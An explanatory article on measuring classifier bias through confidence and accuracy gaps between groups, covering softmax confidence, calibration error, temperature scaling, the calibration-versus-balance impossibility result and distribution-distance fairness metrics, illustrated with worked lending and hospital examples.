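# Confidence gaps and accuracy gaps between groups as measures of classifier bias

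## What softmax confidence, accuracy and calibration are

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as skin photographs into benign or malignant, or loan files into "will repay" or "will default". A neural network classifier usually outputs a probability along with its answer. Suppose a hospital tests one and finds that it gives the right answer for 85% of men and 85% of women, but the probability it outputs with its answers averages 90% for the men and 80% for the women. Does that difference in probability make the classifier biased?

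Comparing only the share of correct answers in each group reveals no problem here. The ten-point difference in reported probability is a confidence gap. To judge whether it is unfair or harmless, we need to know what a reported 90% means, where it comes from and whether the classifier is right nine times in ten when it reports 90%.

### From logits to confidence

For each case, a neural network first computes one raw number per class, the logit. Logits can be negative, can exceed 1 and have no fixed sum, so a last step, the softmax function, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the softmax output for class k is

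$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network sorts chest X-rays into healthy, pneumonia and tuberculosis, and computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for one image. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives outputs of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network picks the class with the highest output, here healthy, and its confidence is that output, 0.67.

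If every logit were twice as large (4, 2 and 0), the network would still pick healthy, but with a confidence of 0.87. The network picks the class with the largest logit, and the differences between the logits determine its confidence. Nothing in the formula ties those differences to how often the network is right.

Confidence in this sense concerns one answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish it from uncertainty, which measures how widely probability is spread over all the possible answers. If a classifier outputs 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for one X-ray and 0.67, 0.17 and 0.16 for another, its confidence is the same for both, but its uncertainty differs slightly.

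Tools that estimate risk usually report a different number, the positive-class score, which is the probability of one fixed class, such as "will reoffend", whether or not the model predicts that class. A defendant with a score of 0.10 and a defendant with a score of 0.90 get opposite predictions, but the model's confidence is 0.90 for both. With two classes, confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the score from 0 to 1.

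Accuracy is the share of cases in which the classifier picks the right class. The base rate is the share of a group that truly belongs to the positive class. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give an invented example in which an algorithm predicts who will fail on parole. In the example, 500 of 1,000 women and 1,000 of 1,500 men fail, so the base rates are 50% and 67%. The algorithm is right about 600 of the women and 900 of the men, so its accuracy is 60% in both groups even though their base rates differ.

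### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value of p.

Calibration is a different property from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model that always answers with a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence still doesn't help identify the 30% of answers that are wrong. A model with 95% accuracy can be badly calibrated if its confidence averages 80%.

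Calibration over a whole population can also hide errors that cancel between groups. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.8 to equal numbers of men and women, and is right for 90% of the men and 70% of the women. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it looks calibrated. Calibration within groups rules this out by applying the requirement to each group separately. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, state it for positive-class scores: of the men with a score of z, a fraction z should truly belong to the positive class, and the same should hold for the women.

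Calibration is a stricter condition on scores than on confidence. For example, a model might give half of a group a score of 0.9 and the other half a score of 0.1, when 80% of the high scorers and none of the low scorers turn out positive. Both scores are off by ten percentage points. But the model has 90% confidence in every prediction, and it picks the right class for 80% of the first half and all of the second, so its overall accuracy is also 90%. Researchers who report that a model "is calibrated for women" should therefore say whether they tested its scores or its confidence.

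If a model is calibrated within a group, its mean confidence for that group equals its accuracy. In the hospital example, mean confidence is 90% for the men and 80% for the women, but accuracy is 85% for both. The classifier is therefore miscalibrated for both groups, overconfident for the men and underconfident for the women.

Researchers check calibration by sorting test cases into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and computing the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots the results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many cases are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent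 only a few people.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number, the average distance between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of cases, M the number of bins, |B_m| the number of cases in bin m, and acc and conf the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An example with 100 cases and two bins:

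| Bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Higher confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Over all 100 cases, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.76, a difference of only 0.05. The ECE is larger because the model is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other, and taking absolute values stops the two gaps from cancelling. For the same reason, we can't tell from the ECE alone whether the model's confidence is too high or too low.

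ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and its estimates are unreliable for small groups. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, add that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same at every confidence level. With that gap, an overconfident model at a confidence of 0.55 is wrong in 50% of cases instead of the implied 45%. At 0.95, it is wrong in 10% instead of 5%, twice as often as implied. They also prove that ECE can be close to zero even when the model makes a few errors with extreme confidence, so a low ECE is weaker evidence about rare cases than about typical ones.

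### Why a softmax output can miss the true frequency

A network learns by lowering a loss on training examples. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.010. With unlimited data, lowering this loss would push the network's probabilities toward the true frequencies, because the expected loss is lowest when the two match.

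But training sets are finite, and a large network can reach a point where it classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly. It can then lower the loss further by scaling up the logits, which pushes the probabilities of its predicted classes towards 1. This does no harm on the training examples it gets right, but it also makes the network more confident in its mistakes on new cases.

Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss got worse, so the network was becoming more accurate but less well calibrated. Its ECE ended at 12.7%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a less accurate five-layer network from the 1990s. This was surprising because research in 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class tasks.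 Greater depth, greater width and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, although the researchers did not claim that they caused it. Dividing all logits by one suitable number (temperature scaling) reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.0% without changing any of its predicted classes.

### What recent tests find

Many later studies confirmed the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues reported, but it no longer holds for image classifiers in general. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand object classes, and found all three underconfident. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but much better calibrated (ECE 0.038).

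When the researchers corrupted the images with blur, noise or fog, the newer networks' accuracy fell but their ECE improved. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and these networks had been underconfident. After further training on medical skin images, however, ConvNeXt and BEiT returned to the older behaviour, in which calibration error grows with classification error. The researchers did not isolate the cause, but they suggest heavy pretraining, data augmentation and architecture as candidates.

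One model can be overconfident and another underconfident on the same images. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* gives 2025 figures for two systems that match chest X-rays from a COVID dataset to written descriptions. BioMedCLIP was right 84% of the time with a mean confidence of 95%, while MedCLIP was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of 50%. I would not guess from a model's age or architecture whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

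Language models are also classifiers, in a sense. At each step they apply a softmax over a vocabulary of word fragments (tokens), so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of the tokens "A" to "D". Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for six open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. They compared each model before and after post-training, when developers tune a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. All six became more accurate but worse calibrated. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, and putting the question in chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points. For the smaller Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.8% and ECE from 0.04 to 0.24. These ECE values cover the probabilities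 of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers, which cover only the picked class.

*BaseCal* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training led to systematic overconfidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) says that language models that grade other models' answers are badly overconfident when researchers read their grades from the next-token softmax.

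The softmax is harder to use for free text because many different strings can express the same answer. Hu and colleagues also note that post-training and the method of choosing tokens both skew the token probabilities. Researchers often ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers instead, which is a different measurement from softmax confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished questions and requested a percentage confidence with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident overall. There is little evidence on the softmax outputs of the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5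 Flash.

### Group criteria that use only the picked class

The familiar criteria for comparing groups don't require confidence scores or calibration. Equal accuracy, which a University of Toronto course page calls accuracy parity, requires the classifier to be right equally often in each group. Equalized odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires it to label the same share of actual positives as positive in each group, and the same share of actual negatives as positive. Demographic parity requires it to label the same share of each group as positive.

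The parole example from Berk and colleagues shows that an algorithm can meet equal accuracy and equalized odds but not demographic parity. The algorithm meets the first two criteria because it correctly flags 60% of those who fail and wrongly flags 40% of those who succeed, among both women and men. It narrowly misses the third because it predicts failure for 50% of the women and 53% of the men.

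All three criteria, when applied to the classes a network picks, do not measure confidence. Suppose a network's logits are doubled for men but left unchanged for women. For a man, the confidence in a case like the X-ray above would rise from 0.67 to 0.87. But as long as the network picks the class with the highest output, each man would still get the same label, so the result of each criterion would not change.

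## Five quantities that are called a confidence gap

To detect a change like the doubled logits, a researcher has to compare the probabilities themselves. At least five ways of doing this may be called a "confidence gap", and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

Two hypothetical lenders each use a model that outputs the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and each approves everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. Lender A's model gives four men the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and four women 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Lender B's model gives every man 0.8 and every woman 0.2.

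| Quantity | What it compares between groups | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-score gap | Average score | 0 | 0.6 |
| Balance gaps | Average score among those who repay, and among those who default | Depends on who repays | 0.6 |
| Confidence gap | Average probability of the picked class | 0.3 | 0 |
| Distribution distance | All the scores, not just their average (here by the measure ABCC, defined below) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
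| Entropy gap | Average spread of probability over the classes, in bits | 0.50 | 0 |

### Which way a model leans, and how far

For groups a and b and a positive-class score S, the mean-score gap and the confidence gap are

$$\bigl|\,E[S \mid a] - E[S \mid b]\,\bigr| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bigl|\,E[\max(S, 1-S) \mid a] - E[\max(S, 1-S) \mid b]\,\bigr|$$

where E stands for the average over a group. The bars drop the sign, so a researcher also has to say which group has the higher value.

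Lender A's scores average 0.5 for both sexes, and it approves half of the men and half of the women, but its mean confidence is 0.9 for the men and 0.6 for the women. The men's higher mean doesn't show that the model favours them, because it includes two men whom the model rejects with a confidence of 0.9. Lender B approves every man and rejects every woman, yet its confidence is 0.8 for everyone.

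With two classes, confidence equals 0.5 plus the score's distance from 0.5. The mean-score gap therefore depends on which class the scores favor in each group, while the confidence gap depends only on how far the scores are from 0.5, so neither gap can be inferred from the other.

A classifier with three or more classes has a mean-score gap for each class but only one confidence gap. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) combines the mean-score gaps for all classes except the last by taking their root mean square. It omits the last class because softmax outputs sum to 1, so that gap can be calculated from the others. The result can still depend on which class comes last. If an X-ray classifier has gaps of +0.06 for healthy, −0.08 for pneumonia and +0.02 for tuberculosis, the formula gives 0.07 with tuberculosis last and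 0.04 with pneumonia last.

Researchers report the confidence gap itself less often than the mean-score gap. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives mean confidence and accuracy by ethnicity and education for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Among respondents with some college education, mean confidence was 58.2% and accuracy 54.8% for White non-Hispanic respondents, compared with 56.0% and 48.2% for Black non-Hispanic respondents. The confidence gap was about 2 percentage points, and the accuracy gap was nearly 7.

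Some researchers count uncertain predictions instead of averaging confidence. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) tested models that detect anxiety from paediatric mental health text and found that the share of uncertain predictions was about 5 percentage points higher for girls than for boys. The size of such a gap depends on the confidence below which a prediction counts as uncertain. With a cutoff of 0.7, all of Lender A's predictions for women are uncertain and none of those for men are. With a cutoff of 0.95, all predictions for both groups are uncertain, so the gap disappears.

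### Scores among people with the same outcome

A mean-score gap may simply reflect different repayment rates between groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan therefore compared average scores only among people with the same true outcome. Their condition of balance for the positive class requires people whose true outcome is positive to have the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people whose true outcome is negative. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if people with negative outcomes in one group have higher scores than those in another, they have done nothing to warrant the higher scores.

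*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) defines error rates from the same averages. The generalized false-positive rate is the average score among actual negatives, and the generalized false-negative rate is the average of one minus the score among actual positives. These are the ordinary error rates if the model outputs only 0 or 1. With graded scores, a borrower who scores 0.7, gets the loan and repays it still adds 0.3 to the generalized false-negative total.

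Of the five quantities, only the balance gaps depend on who turns out to be positive. Suppose that Lender A's two highest-scoring men and two highest-scoring women repay, and the rest default. The average score among repayers is then 0.9 for men and 0.6 for women, and among defaulters it is 0.1 for men and 0.4 for women, so both balance gaps are 0.3. If instead one high scorer and one low scorer of each sex repay, repayers and defaulters of both sexes average 0.5, and both balance gaps are zero. In both cases the confidence gap is 0.3 and accuracy is equal between the sexes, at 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

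A model can meet the balance conditions without being "equally sure" about every group. In the second case, Lender A meets both conditions exactly, although its confidence differs by 30 points between groups. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* also warns against reading the conditions as a requirement to be "equally sure", but its reason is that a calibrated model usually can't meet them.

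### Why calibration and balance conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups and the two balance conditions can all hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

The proof rests on one property of calibrated scores: over a whole group, they add up to the number of positives, so the group's mean score equals its base rate. Call the base rate μ, the average score of the true negatives x and the average score of the true positives y. Then

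$$\mu = (1-\mu)\,x + \mu\,y = x + \mu\,(y - x)$$

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)(y - x)$$

If the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive case must have a score of 1 and every negative case a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

For example, suppose 80% of older borrowers and 50% of younger ones repay. If a calibrated model gives defaulters an average score of 0.4 in both groups, repayers must average 0.9 among the older borrowers and 0.6 among the younger. When base rates are equal, a model can always meet all three conditions by giving everybody the base rate, though such scores can't distinguish one person from another.

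The theorem clarified a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, African-Americans had higher average risk estimates than white defendants. Others replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true, because when base rates differ, a calibrated tool that makes mistakes must violate at least one of the balance conditions.

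The theorem does not rule out equal error rates in the picked class. The blog post gives an example with two groups of 50 people, with 40 positives in the first group and 10 in the second. A classifier flags all the positives and 20% of the negatives in each group, so its ordinary error rates are equal. Calibrated scores for the people it flags are 40/42 in the first group and 10/18 in the second, and zero for everyone else. The true positives' scores therefore average 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, so the scores are out of balance even though the yes-or-no decisions have equal error rates.

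*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on the imbalance that calibration forces on a model. The bound shrinks as the groups' base rates get closer and as the average error of the scores falls. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%. A model whose mean scores match those rates could average 0.80 for actual positives and 0.20 for actual negatives in the first group, and 0.76 and 0.16 in the second. Both balance gaps would be only 0.04. This helps to explain why researchers who ran tests on 18 real datasets, cited in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), found plenty of models that came close to meeting theoretically incompatible criteria. I would treat the theorem as a serious obstacle where base rates are far apart and prediction is poor, and as a minor one elsewhere.

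The conflict also depends on the outcome being binary. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) constructs an imperfect model of a non-binary outcome that satisfies calibration and balance even though the groups' average outcomes differ. For binary outcomes, it describes the imbalance required of a calibrated model as a budget that must be divided between the positive and negative classes.

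Pleiss and colleagues tried to keep calibration while equalizing only one of the two generalized error rates, or a weighted sum of them. They showed that, where this is possible, the best method is to replace the scores of randomly chosen members of the lower-error group with that group's base rate. This makes predictions worse for that group without improving them for the other, and the researchers called the method unsatisfactory.

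### Distances between whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average score even when their scores are distributed differently, as at Lender A. Their approval rates can also match at one threshold and differ at others. Lender A approves half of each sex at a threshold of 0.5. If it raised the threshold to 0.7, it would approve half of the men and none of the women. At 0.3, it would approve half of the men and all of the women.

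*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures to close this loophole. ΔDP is the usual symbol for a gap in demographic parity, which researchers compute either as the mean-score gap or as the gap in approval rates at one threshold. Thresholds often change after a model is in use, such as when a college has more applicants or fewer places than the year before, so the researchers wanted measures that are zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions.

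The first measure, the area between the probability density curves (ABPC), compares how densely each group's scores cluster around each value x. The second, the area between the cumulative distribution curves (ABCC), compares the share of each group with scores up to x:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \int_0^1 |f_a(x) - f_b(x)|\,dx \qquad \mathrm{ABCC} = \int_0^1 |F_a(x) - F_b(x)|\,dx$$

Here f is a group's density and F is its cumulative share. ABPC ranges from 0 to 2 and reaches 2 when the groups have no scores in common. ABCC ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the average gap in approval rates over all possible thresholds. For Lender A, that gap is 0.5 at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere, so ABCC is 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

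ABCC is also the smallest average distance we would have to move one group's scores to match the other's. With two classes, moving a score by 0.1 changes confidence by at most 0.1, so neither the mean-score gap nor the confidence gap can exceed ABCC. A small ABCC rules out a large confidence gap, but a large ABCC could come from a difference in lean, in confidence or in both.

ABPC does not change if we transform all scores by the same invertible function. The researchers consider this an advantage, but it limits what ABPC can show about confidence. Temperature scaling is such a function when there are two classes, so a developer could make a model much more or less confident, and change its confidence gap, without changing its ABPC.

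Han and colleagues tested the measures on census data, using a four-layer network that predicts income or employment. They compared the plain network with two attempts to make it fairer. One added a penalty for the mean-score gap to the training loss. The other, adversarial debiasing, trained a second network to guess each person's group from the first network's output, and trained the first to prevent it from succeeding. These are their averages over ten runs for men and women in the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000:

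| Version | Accuracy | Mean-score gap | ABPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.5% | 0.259 | 0.99 |
| Penalty on the mean-score gap | 85.0% | 0.013 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 76.3% | 0.006 | 0.88 |

The penalty removed 95% of the mean-score gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but the two distributions remained far apart. In one test on face photographs, the same penalty cut the mean-score gap from 0.44 to 0.14 while ABPC rose from 0.47 to 0.66. Adversarial debiasing had the best ABCC in all eight census comparisons and the best ABPC in six. Its accuracy on Adult is less impressive than it looks, because about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting low income for everybody would be nearly as accurate. The researchers concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much demographic parity reduces accuracy.

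Before any attempt at repair, however, ABCC and the mean-score gap were identical in most of these tests. This happens when one group's scores are higher throughout the distribution, so the cumulative curves never cross. After the penalty, the two measures differed. For men and women in the employment data, the mean-score gap fell from 0.067 to 0.004, while ABCC fell only from 0.071 to 0.033. On this evidence, ABCC is most useful for checking models already trained to have equal mean scores. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) still uses it as one of its evaluation metrics.

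Because ABCC is an average over thresholds, it can hide a large gap at one of them. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, compared their own method of fair training with an existing one on the Adult data. The existing method had the better ABCC, 0.066 against 0.072, but its approval rates differed between groups by 24 points at its worst threshold, against 14 for theirs. They proposed reporting the largest gap between the cumulative curves, with an option to ignore spikes that cover only a very narrow range of scores.

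Education researchers arrived at nearly the same measure as ABPC. In *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, Verger, Fan and colleagues study models that predict whether students will pass a course. Their Model Absolute Density Distance (MADD) sorts each group's scores into equal-width bins and adds up the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each bin. Like ABPC, it runs from 0 to 2, and the researchers prove that it estimates the same area between density curves.

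MADD depends on the bin width. With bins 0.1 wide, it is 2 for both lenders, because no man and woman share a bin. With bins 0.5 wide, it is still 2 for Lender B but 0 for Lender A, because each bin holds half the men and half the women. Verger and colleagues give a procedure that searches for a range of widths over which the result is stable.

### Whether groups should have equal distributions

ABPC, ABCC and MADD all treat identical distributions as the ideal, which is doubtful when base rates differ. A calibrated model's mean score equals the base rate, so unequal base rates require unequal mean scores. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that the difference in base rates can't exceed the mean-score gap plus the difference between the groups' calibration errors. If 80% of one group and 50% of another repay, and a model gives both groups identical score distributions, the errors in its average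 predicted chance of repayment must differ by 30 percentage points between the groups. Base rate tracking, a rival criterion, requires the mean-score gap to equal the difference in base rates.

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) repeats two older objections to demographic parity, both from Hardt, Price and Srebro. They are that the criterion is too strong, because it excludes even a perfect predictor when base rates differ, and too weak, because a firm can satisfy it by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from another. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which 30% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, and a classifier satisfies parity but misses half of the qualified women.

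Comparing whole distributions does not resolve the second objection. Suppose a lender keeps the same set of scores for women but reassigns them among the women at random. Those scores no longer contain any information about which women will repay, yet ABPC, ABCC, MADD, the mean-score gap and the confidence gap all stay the same.

Defenders of distribution measures reply that the recorded outcomes may themselves be unfair. Verger and colleagues deliberately left true labels out of MADD because hidden historical biases can affect who passes a course. Where two groups may acceptably have different distributions, they recommend a measure that takes the true outcomes into account. The dispute is therefore partly about the labels. The less an analyst trusts them, the weaker the evidence from a difference in recorded base rates, and the stronger the case for equal distributions. Some researchers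 also look for moral grounds for parity, as in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020).

Even where parity is a reasonable goal, it may not be needed at every score. *Decision-centric fairness* (De Vos, Van Belle and colleagues, 2025) calls ABPC and ABCC too rigid because they penalize differences at thresholds that nobody would use. For example, a company that can afford discounts only for the customers most likely to leave acts only on the highest scores. The paper's versions of the measures count differences only above the lowest threshold that the company might adopt. This restriction is sensible if the scores serve no other purpose, but differences below the threshold can still matter if staff also read those scores.

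### Entropy and three kinds of variance

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes. For one case it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, H is 0 bits when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives each class 0.5. For Lender A, H averages 0.47 bits for the men and 0.97 for the women. For Lender B, it averages 0.72 for both sexes, because scores of 0.8 and 0.2 are equally far from 0.5.

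In a single two-class case, higher confidence always means lower entropy. This doesn't always hold for group averages, so two groups can have an entropy gap without a confidence gap. If a model's confidence is 0.8 in every case from one group and alternates between 1.0 and 0.6 in the other, mean confidence is 0.8 for both groups, but mean entropy is 0.72 bits for the first and 0.49 bits for the second.

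*Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) proposes equal average uncertainty across groups as a definition of fairness, and states that it neither implies nor follows from fairness in the predictions. The two may be connected in practice. *DispaRisk* (2024) found that when models were more uncertain about a group, they often assigned more of its members to the most common class in the data. This either widened or narrowed the existing disparity, depending on the group and class.

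"Variance" is more ambiguous than entropy because it can refer to more than one thing. One is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest at a probability of 0.5. At Lender A, this is 0.09 for each man and 0.24 for each woman. Another is the variance of the scores within a group, which De Vos and colleagues mention as a way to compare groups beyond their averages. At Lender A, this is 0.16 for the men and 0.01 for the women. Because the first is higher for the women and the second is higher for the men, readers can't use a report that a model has "higher variance for women" unless its author says which variance is meant.

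The remaining quantity is the variance of a prediction when developers retrain the model with different data or random settings. A model can be highly confident about an applicant in every training run and still change its answer between runs, so the softmax output from a single run can't show this variance. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that predictions for groups with fewer training examples changed more often, even between stages of a single training run. In tests on the COMPAS data, *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) found that individual models could have unequal error rates between groups, but that averaging over many retrained models made the rates nearly equal. A gap in any of the five quantities may therefore be partly due to chance if it is measured on only one trained network.

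## Splitting a confidence gap into an accuracy gap and a calibration gap

Chance variation between training runs is one reason to be careful with a single measured gap. Another is that a confidence gap combines a difference in how often the model is right about each group with a difference in how far its confidence is above or below that accuracy. Subtracting the accuracy gap from the confidence gap leaves the second difference, the calibration gap.

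### The identity

Let C be a group's mean confidence and A its accuracy, so that its net overconfidence is C − A. For groups a and b,

$$C_a - C_b = (A_a - A_b) + \bigl[(C_a - A_a) - (C_b - A_b)\bigr]$$

In words, the confidence gap equals the accuracy gap plus the difference in net overconfidence. The accuracies on the right-hand side cancel, so the equation holds for every classifier and every test set. It is arithmetic, not an empirical finding. Here are three cases with invented numbers, each gap being the men's figure minus the women's:

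| Case | Confidence (men, women) | Accuracy (men, women) | Confidence gap | Accuracy gap | Difference in net overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups calibrated | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Equal accuracy (the hospital classifier) | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Equal confidence | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

If a model is calibrated for both groups, net overconfidence is zero in each, and the confidence gap equals the accuracy gap. The calibrated model in the table is less confident about women because it is wrong about them twice as often. Critics of this confidence gap are objecting to the accuracy gap, or to whatever makes the women's cases harder to classify. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses an example about coins to explore a separate question, whether a fair predictor could be more certain about one group.

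A model can have equal confidence and accuracy gaps without being calibrated. For example, the two gaps are equal if a model is overconfident by ten points for both men and women.

If accuracy is equal and confidence differs, the model must be miscalibrated for at least one group, but the two gaps alone don't show which. If accuracy is 85% for both groups, a ten-point confidence gap could come from mean confidence of 90% and 80%, 95% and 85%, or 85% and 75%. In the last two cases, mean confidence matches accuracy for one group. Researchers therefore need to report net overconfidence for each group, with its sign.

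They also need enough test cases to establish that accuracy is equal. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85% for both sexes, and a hospital tests it on 400 men and 400 women. In 19 out of 20 such tests, the measured accuracy gap will be somewhere between zero and about five points by chance alone. A five-point confidence gap in a test of that size is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

Finally, equal confidence can hide an accuracy gap. In the bottom row of the table, the model is 20 points more accurate for men than for women, but it is underconfident by 5 points for men and overconfident by 15 for women, so its confidence is 0.85 for both. A doctor who takes 0.85 at face value expects 15 errors per 100 women, but the model makes 30.

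Real data can come close to this. In the XGBoost figures from *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, net overconfidence was 3.4 points for White respondents with some college education and 7.8 points for Black respondents with the same education. Subtracting this 4.4-point difference from the accuracy gap of 6.6 points leaves a confidence gap of 2.2 points, so the model's confidence reflected only a third of the accuracy gap.

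Many researchers publish the ECE for each group instead of net overconfidence. The absolute value of net overconfidence can't exceed the ECE, because the ECE doesn't let errors in different bins cancel. The confidence gap and the accuracy gap therefore differ by at most the sum of the two groups' ECEs. If these are 0.02 for men and 0.03 for women, the two gaps are within five points of each other. Equal ECEs don't rule out a calibration gap, because the ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If the hospital classifier gives every man 0.90 and every woman 0.80, and is right 85% of the time for both, its ECE is 0.05 for each sex, but miscalibration accounts for the entire ten-point confidence gap.

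The identity applies only to the probability of the predicted class. That probability is the reported chance of being right, and its counterpart is accuracy, which is how often the model is right. Entropy and variance have no such counterpart, and two calibrated groups with equal accuracy can still differ in average entropy.

### How temperature scaling works

A developer can change net overconfidence without changing accuracy. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

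$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 doesn't change the output. For the chest X-ray with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51. At very high temperatures, the probability of every class approaches 1/K, and at temperatures near zero, the probability of the predicted class approaches 1. The order of the classes never changes, so the model makes the same predictions at any temperature.

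In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature always makes the output for a single input more uncertain, by a broad family of measures that includes entropy. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class, so a more flexible method with the same guarantee must be nonlinear.

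Guo and colleagues chose T by minimizing the usual training loss on held-out labelled validation data. This lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of network and dataset they tried. On bird photographs, ECE fell from 9.2% to 1.9%. The exception was a set of news articles on which the network was already well calibrated. Matrix scaling, which fits a matrix of weights instead of one number, raised ECE on the bird photographs to 21.1% because it had too many weights for the small validation set.

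*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) gives another way to choose T. As Mattei and Loureiro explain, this method picks the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy on the validation data, which sets the identity's net overconfidence term to zero.

Either method can succeed for a whole population but leave errors within groups that cancel each other out. If the hospital classifier is used on equal numbers of men and women, its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 85% overall, so matching them gives a temperature of 1, which leaves its confidence in each prediction unchanged.

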